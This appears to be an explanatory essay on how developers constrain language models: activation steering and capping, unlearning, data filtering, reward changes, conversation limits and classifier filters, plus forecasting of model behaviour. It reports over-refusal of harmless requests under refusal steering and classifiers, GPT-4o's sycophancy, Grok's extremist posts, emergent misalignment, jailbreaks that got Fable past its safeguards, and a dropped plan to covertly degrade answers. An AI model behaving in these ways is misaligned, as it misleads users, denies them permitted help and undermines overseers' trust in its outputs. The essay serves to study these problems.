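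Izawa and colleagues measured the damage in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using six personas that included "evil", "sycophancy" and "humorous". A judge model scored how strongly each response showed the trait and how coherent it was. Coherence fell whether they strengthened or suppressed a trait, but it fell earlier and more steeply when they strengthened it. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. One reason may be that a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which leaves little text to become incoherent. A developer who checked a steered model only with MMLU could therefore miss the damage to its writing.

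Izawa and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to the fact that steering usually acts on the residual stream. Every layer adds its results to this running total, so a change there disturbs everything the model has computed so far. They traced the personas to three attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) in a single layer. Steering only those heads produced the traits with much less loss of coherence.

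### Effects on other behaviour

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested directions found by a sparse autoencoder, called features, instead of directions computed from differences between prompts. Earlier that year, the company had increased the strength of one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers now chose 29 features related to social bias and politics and varied the strength of each from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's scores on tests of knowledge barely changed. Outside that range they dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model was sometimes unusable. The researchers were surprised that the same range applied to all 29 features.

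Even inside the safe range, the features often had effects that their labels did not suggest. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The labels describe the text in which a feature is active, which turned out to be a poor guide to the effect of turning the feature up. Two other features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested, with little or no loss of accuracy.

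In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that written instructions and steering had comparable side effects on political answers. Some of these side effects may therefore come from opinions that tend to appear together in the model's training text. If so, choosing the steering direction more carefully wouldn't remove them.

A falling bias score can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes.

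*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such effects are. The researchers steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge model score every response on 67 behaviours. On average, steering towards one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. Much of this followed a single pattern, in which steering made responses more elaborate or more terse and many other scores changed accordingly.

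The effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made responses admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The geometry behind Young's theory of the alignment tax doesn't allow this, because the sign of an effect depends only on the angle between two arrows, which is the same both ways. In a real model, the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the one that later layers use to detect it.

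Ong and colleagues found that a steering direction's overlap with the refusal direction didn't indicate how much refusal would change. They also found that, in general, similarity between directions explained at most 23% of side effects. These findings undermine a common safety check, in which a developer compares a new steering direction with the refusal direction and assumes that little overlap means little risk.

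They had more success by following the disturbance through the network. They used ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects a later one, then estimated what the change there would do to each behaviour. Before any steering, this method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68 to 78% of the large side effects.

### Turning up refusal

The damage can be much larger when the aim is safety. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had safety training. They found a feature that made refusals more likely and held it at a fixed high value. For comparison, they gave the unsteered model a written instruction to consider safety before responding. All figures are percentages.

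| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Written instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

At the higher setting, the model refused two thirds of harmless requests, and its mathematics score fell by more than half. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, it chose option C far more often than any other. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the ability tests, so the lower scores came from wrong answers rather than over-refusal.

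They then ran the control that Huang and colleagues' experiment on refusal training had lacked. They amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, and this could reduce the model's ability even more than amplifying the refusal feature did. One response named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss of ability therefore came from the method, not from making the model safer. The loss may be smaller with a better sparse autoencoder, since theirs had only 24,576 features.

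Against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the written instruction cut the average success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%, slightly more than the strongest steering, which cut it to 32.6%.

Steering a harmless request towards refusal achieves nothing, so an obvious improvement is to leave such requests alone. *FineSteer* (2026) measures how closely a request resembles those that need steering, and steers it only if the resemblance exceeds a learned threshold. This protects ordinary requests as long as the threshold sorts them correctly, but a harmless request that looks harmful still gets steered.

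### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering directly with its alternatives. They took 500 concepts and tried to make two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, work each concept into their responses to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

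score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the combined score zero, so a method can't do well by forcing the concept into gibberish.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, and fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0.615. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues designed themselves, learned its directions from examples and scored 0.543. Adding a difference between averages scored 0.239, and turning up the matching sparse autoencoder feature scored 0.165. The gap between prompting and adding a difference between averages was wider in the larger model, because prompting rose from about 0.71 to 1.07 while the other method stayed at 0.24. With every steering method, the model followed its instructions less well as the steering got stronger.

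The poor result for sparse autoencoders was partly due to how their features were labelled. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the tags people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the sites, steering then scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching features, up to 50 at a time, while Wu and colleagues had fixed their concepts in advance. The result therefore shows that a sparse autoencoder contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for the particular behaviour a developer needs to change. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage and consider it less useful in products than in research.

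*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, describes a more promising method. It extracts directions for hundreds of concepts, and the paper reports that newer and larger models are easier to steer. The paper also reports that steering can improve ability beyond what prompting achieves, which goes against AxBench's ranking of prompting above steering. The two studies obtained their directions in different ways, and this can greatly affect the results. Within AxBench, steering scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.543 depending on the method. According to UC San Diego, the researchers couldn't test closed commercial models such as Claude, because steering requires access to the activations, which only the company has.

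On this evidence, steering isn't generally more precise than training. AxBench also favours prompting, because its tasks, such as mentioning baseball in a poem, are the kind of request that models learn to follow. Prompting is weaker when a user tries to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. Steering is more useful in that case, because the user's text can't remove the adjustment.

### Steering during training

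Persona vectors can also be used during training, so that the finished model doesn't need steering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers can add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune the model. Suppose the training examples are slightly sycophantic, and fitting them would normally shift the activations by 3v, where v is the sycophancy vector. If the program already adds 3v, the model can fit the examples without building that shift into its weights. The developer then removes the vector, and the model is left without the trait.

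The method resembles inoculation prompting but uses a vector instead of a written instruction. The finished model runs without the vector, so it avoids the loss of coherence that steering causes during use. Training could still have other side effects, and the developer has to know beforehand which trait to guard against, which nobody would have known in the case of goblins.

### Limiting activations instead of shifting them

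A constant adjustment to a model's activations affects every response, including those that were already fine. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to intervene only when a model strays. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted the average activations during role-play from the average when the models answered as their usual assistant. The resulting direction measures how closely a model's behaviour matches that assistant. The models stayed close to it in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature, even though nobody was trying to make them misbehave.

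To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor, τ, on the activations along this direction:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, so h · v is the position along the axis. If the floor is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping.

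They tested capping with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B, and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without an overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

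Capping's result is about as good as those of the best training methods. The null-space training of Niu and colleagues roughly halved successful harmful requests on one benchmark, also with little loss of ability, but the models and attacks were too different to compare the two methods properly. The figure for capping is probably somewhat too favourable, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests. None of the four ability tests measures over-refusal. Lu and colleagues also report that the floor is close to the average position of the model's ordinary replies, which suggests that capping slightly alters many responses that needed no correction.

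*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applied capping to Qwen3-32B and found that floors calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal answers in some language lie below the English floor, capping pushes all of them, although it was meant for rare cases. Beaglehole and colleagues found that directions for concepts carry over well between languages. Both findings can be true, because a floor also depends on where ordinary answers lie along the direction.

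### Removing knowledge

Developers sometimes want to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, while keeping the rest of its knowledge of biology. This is called unlearning. In 2024, Farrell and colleagues used steering to do this in small Gemma models. When they pushed biology features to strongly negative values, the models failed some questions about dangerous biology that they had previously answered correctly. Suppressing a single feature did little other damage, but suppressing several topics at once had side effects at least as large as those of RMU, a leading unlearning method that changes the model's weights.

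RMU builds something like steering into the network. Nathaniel Li and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, trained a model so that hazardous text pushes its activations in a random direction, while ordinary text leaves them roughly as they were before the training. In a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Overall accuracy on MMLU fell by only about one point, but it fell much more in introductory virology and computer security, because the method had also removed harmless knowledge close to its target.

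A model with a low score might still hold facts that it no longer produces. In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested for this by applying unlearning to a collection of facts, retraining the model on some of them, and then asking about the others, which nobody could work out from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. Retraining couldn't have taught them the second group, so most of the knowledge had survived in the weights, where anyone able to fine-tune the model could recover it. A company can prevent this by keeping its weights private, but it can't withdraw the knowledge after publishing them.

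## What happened when companies constrained products in use

Knowledge can survive unlearning, so a company that plans to publish a model's weights has good reason to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this in 2026 with material about hacking. Other companies have changed a product's rewards, rewritten its instructions, cut its conversations short or put filters around it. In each case, the company chose which results to publish.

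### Leaving out the hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion weights. Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the skill to security-related text in a late stage of general training and to security exercises among the reward-training tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

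Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removal, a control that companies rarely publish. In each task, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

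The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This is probably because exploiting a flaw in a program requires understanding the program, which ordinary coding practice teaches. Young's theory of the alignment tax predicts that a larger network would still have this kind of overlap.

Moonshot told Reuters that its new Kimi model had retained general coding skills (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That is a strong result, but without the unfiltered version's score on the same test, we can't tell whether curbing the model's hacking ability reduced its coding ability.

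Companies that publish a model's weights have few ways to constrain how it is used, since anyone who downloads it can delete the filters around it or fine-tune away its refusals. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that even without such tampering, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking in tests by American and British government evaluators.

Removing dangerous material before training may work better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to dangerous biology. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without reducing their general ability. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. But hacking ability may be harder to filter out than knowledge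 of biology, because it depends less on particular facts and more on general skill.

### An update that flattered users

Changing a model's rewards is a less direct way to constrain it, and a company can weaken that constraint by accident. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot began praising almost any idea, including destructive ones. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

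According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then watched usage and feedback for two days and changed the model's written instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

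Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 60% and the ratings for 40%, the totals are

honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training now favours flattery, although the main reward still prefers honesty by as much as before.

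The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Running more of the same tests might have revealed a rare failure, but it wouldn't have revealed this common one, because the tests didn't measure it.

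OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

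Reducing the flattery also caused trouble. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of cases on a targeted test, down from 14.5%. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and within about a day the company promised to bring back GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A week later it made GPT-5 warmer.

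It is hard to know how much of the protest was about flattery, because GPT-5 also wrote in a different style, and on launch day a fault in the system that chose between its faster and slower versions made it seem less capable than it was. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, since users had to pay for access and select it from a menu.

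### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI took months to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

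The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare outputs from reward training that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. They then checked which rewards gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality did so in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples also found the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre", "pigeon" and "frog", although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

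OpenAI used training records, which outsiders don't have, to explain the habit without following the computations inside the network. A developer can therefore explain some of a network's behaviour from how it was trained, even if the network is a black box in the sense that nobody can follow its inner workings.

For later models, OpenAI filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5, it relied on the written instruction in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the weights that produce it.

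### A few lines of instructions

Written instructions can do harm as quickly as they suppress a habit. Late on July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated the code that ran its chatbot Grok's account on the social network X. The next day Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

xAI apologised on July 12 and published an explanation. The update had been live for 16 hours and had changed Grok's instructions but not the underlying language model. Engineers looked for the cause by testing Grok with parts of the instructions removed. They blamed instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these led Grok to match the extremist views in some users' posts when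 its other rules should have stopped it.

xAI's tests are better evidence about the cause than a guess from the timing would be. Outsiders still can't separate the effects completely, because xAI had also told Grok a few days earlier not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and it withdrew that line on July 8. In any case, the model could already write such posts before the update. Its earlier instructions had made them unlikely, and a few sentences were enough to undo that.

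### Five questions to a conversation

Microsoft used a much cruder constraint in February 2023. It had opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to testers on February 7. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. In a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that it might copy the tone of the user's messages.

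On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. Like Pomerleau's limit on how sharply the van could turn, this worked without any explanation of what was happening inside the network. Microsoft's data suggested that few people would notice, since the vast majority of users found their answers within five questions and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

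The users who did notice complained loudly, and some wrote that Microsoft had "lobotomised" the chatbot. On February 21 the company raised the limits to six questions per conversation and 60 per day, and kept raising them over the following months. A limit on length affects only people with long tasks, who may be few but may also value the product most.

### Filters around the model

A filter can be more selective than a limit on length. An input filter checks the request and can block it before the model answers, while an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both usually rely on a classifier, a separate, smaller network trained to recognise forbidden content. Neither filter changes the main model's weights.

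In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested its filters on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A newer version, from January 2026, wrongly refuses about 0.05% of real requests and adds roughly 1% to the computation.

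Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A cheap classifier screens everything, and an expensive one looks only at what the first finds suspicious:

added cost = cost of cheap check + (share passed on × cost of expensive check)

If the first check adds 0.5% to compute and sends 2% of requests to a second check that adds 25%, the total increase is 0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1%. The first check adds little because it reads activations that the main model already computes.

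If dangerous requests are rare, even a very accurate filter will block more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and the filter catches 95 of them. If it also wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, that is about 500 harmless requests, or 84% of everything it blocks. The company can make the filter less sensitive, but the filter will then miss more dangerous requests.

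### One network, two products

Anthropic's newest models depend heavily on such filters. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to a small group of organisations. On June 9 it launched a successor as two products, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved organisations, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable when Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor.

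At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. This isn't an error rate, because it includes the requests that Anthropic meant to block. Nor can it be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many requests. If each request had a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, the chance for a session of 20 requests would be

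1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The restrictions affected some users far more than others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology, and that a journalist who asked Fable "What is protein?" got the weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in outside tests affected by the safeguards. The network had lost no scientific knowledge, but the safeguards stopped Fable from answering questions it could have answered.

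On a test of longer tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of those it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Judging by these figures, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, well above the rate for ordinary sessions. This lowered the overall pass rate by less than one percentage point, although the diverted tasks may have differed in difficulty from the rest.

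One constraint caused particular anger because it would have been hidden from users. Anthropic had planned to lower the quality of Fable's answers when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Critics objected that nobody could then trust a test of the model, or tell whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened. The company dropped the plan the day after the launch, and now openly passes these requests to a weaker model.

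On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

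Some of the false alarms are intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but close to the forbidden area. Because of this safety margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter tends to get answers only to those probably harmless requests. The company made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

A better classifier can reduce false alarms without reducing the safety margin for dangerous requests. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in more detail and retrained it. This cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least that share of the earlier diversions were unnecessary by the company's own standard. Requests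 about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

### Whether constraint loses customers or wins them

The commercial argument against constraint is that people will leave for a product that refuses less. Complaints about Bing, GPT-5 and Fable show that constraints annoy some users, and the trial of the flattering GPT-4o suggests that users may prefer a less constrained model even when its developer considers it worse. Anthropic even charges Fable's customers for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, including those about biology. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

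Complaints don't show how many customers leave, however, and companies publish little about that. Bing passed 100 million daily users in early March 2023, while its limits on conversations were still in force. But the chatbot was new and getting a lot of attention, so Bing might have grown faster without the limits.

The argument for constraint is that some products couldn't be sold widely without it. Fable is the clearest example. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Doubts about safeguards can also stop sales, as in June, when Fable was suspended and Anthropic couldn't sell it for almost three weeks.

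The evidence that businesses will pay more for a constrained model is weaker. In a mid-2025 survey, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 32% of the business market for language models, ahead of OpenAI's 25%. But Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the businesses surveyed chose models mainly for their performance. Grok's behaviour also didn't deter one very large customer. On July 14, 2025, six days after the Hitler posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although the negotiations had probably begun long before.

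Safeguards can also deter businesses. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* treats this as a factor for buyers to weigh. A bank that wants a predictable assistant for its customers may welcome strict filters but object to this storage, while a drug company may want fewer filters. Organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

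Fable and Mythos share a network, but Anthropic charges the same price for both and decides who may buy Mythos, so their sales don't measure how much customers would pay to have safeguards removed.

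## Tests of how well people and models predict a model's behaviour

A company that sells a model relies on a forecast that the model will behave with customers much as it did in testing. Researchers have scored many kinds of forecasts about models. Forecasts of a model's average error are very good, but forecasts of how it will respond to a particular request are often poor.

### Average error

The average training error (−log p), or loss, falls so regularly as models grow that researchers describe it with a formula called a scaling law:

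loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to small training runs, then use it to predict the error of a large one.

Using the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should reach a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would need a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to about 1.81. The typical probability of the right token would rise from about 14% to 16%. The formula gives this small improvement quite precisely, but it can't be used to predict what the larger model will be able to do.

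Even the loss is predictable only if researchers train the small models well. The two most influential early studies disagreed about whether the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data or at the same rate, and many early language models were trained on too little text as a result. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning for much of these problems. They trained models with as few as 4 million weights and varied settings that developers choose in advance, such as the step size. They couldn't fit a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

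### From error to ability

Customers care more about how well a model performs tasks than about its loss, and some forecasts of task scores have worked. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of coding problems from training runs that used a thousandth of the computation. On individual problems, though, a larger model sometimes did worse than a smaller one.

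Such successes may be the exception. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Small changes in the set-up also affected the pattern. Scores on one test of common sense were irregular in one group's experiments but followed a clear trend in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

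There is some evidence that models trained to the same loss on the same data have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This doesn't contradict the result for the 46 tasks, because a developer may know that two models will match without knowing what either will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Forecasters have the most trouble with abilities that large models have but small models seem to lack entirely. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a dangerous ability could also appear without warning.

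Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates the jump. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, then

chance of a correct answer = q⁵

As q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden gain. A short test makes the gain look even more sudden, because a model that is right 3% of the time will more often than not score zero on 20 questions.

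Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they kept the models' answers but changed the scoring from all-or-nothing to the number of wrong digits, the jumps turned into smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

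The reply is convincing for arithmetic, but it doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two multiple-choice exams, scored by the probability models assigned to the right answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved.

Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. Developers usually train a large model from only one random start. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models repeatedly from different random starts and found that on some tasks the runs split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't. The share of successful runs changed smoothly as the models grew, but a series with one run per size could show a sharp jump. A forecaster who knows that 30% of runs succeed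 at a given size still can't tell whether the next run will succeed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that the metric explains some sudden abilities but not all, and that researchers still can't tell which jumps reflect a real change inside the network. The jump from 3% to 59% is real for someone who needs the whole sum to be right, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, a developer who tracked the errors per digit could have anticipated it.

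### What people expect after seeing one answer

Most users try a model on a few questions and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses in an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral judgement, and the survey collected 18,972 such responses.

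For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds at all. BERT, a small language model, learned to predict when they would. Given one pair that changed someone's mind and one that didn't, it identified the pair that did 81% of the time. BERT predicts that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

People often expected things of a model that would have been reasonable to expect of a person, and were wrong. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but got an almost identical puzzle wrong. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made participants more confident that the model would get the other question right.

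Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models. If b is a person's estimated confidence that the model will be right, the person earns b points when it is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A large α suits a cautious user, for whom trusting a wrong answer would be very harmful. They divided the total by the maximum possible. With α = 1, GPT-4 came first, at 0.569. With α = 99, for a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, behind the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392. They conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are very harmful.

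That conclusion needs some care because, with α so large, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − b on questions the model got wrong. The figures mean that people would be about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. That difference is tiny, and the score does not reflect how many fewer mistakes GPT-4 makes. BERT also supplied the values of b in this comparison, since no participants had judged those pairs. It is more worrying that confidence in wrong answers was well above 50% for every model. All eight models are now old, and users may have since learned to expect odd failures.

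### Asking experts in advance

Experts have more information than survey participants, but few of their forecasts have been recorded. One record concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made models hostile in unrelated conversations. Before publishing, the researchers described the experiment to other people and asked them to predict the outcome. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that "people did not expect the result". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper, describes the experts' responses as showing that the result was highly unexpected, and calls this an alarming gap in understanding.

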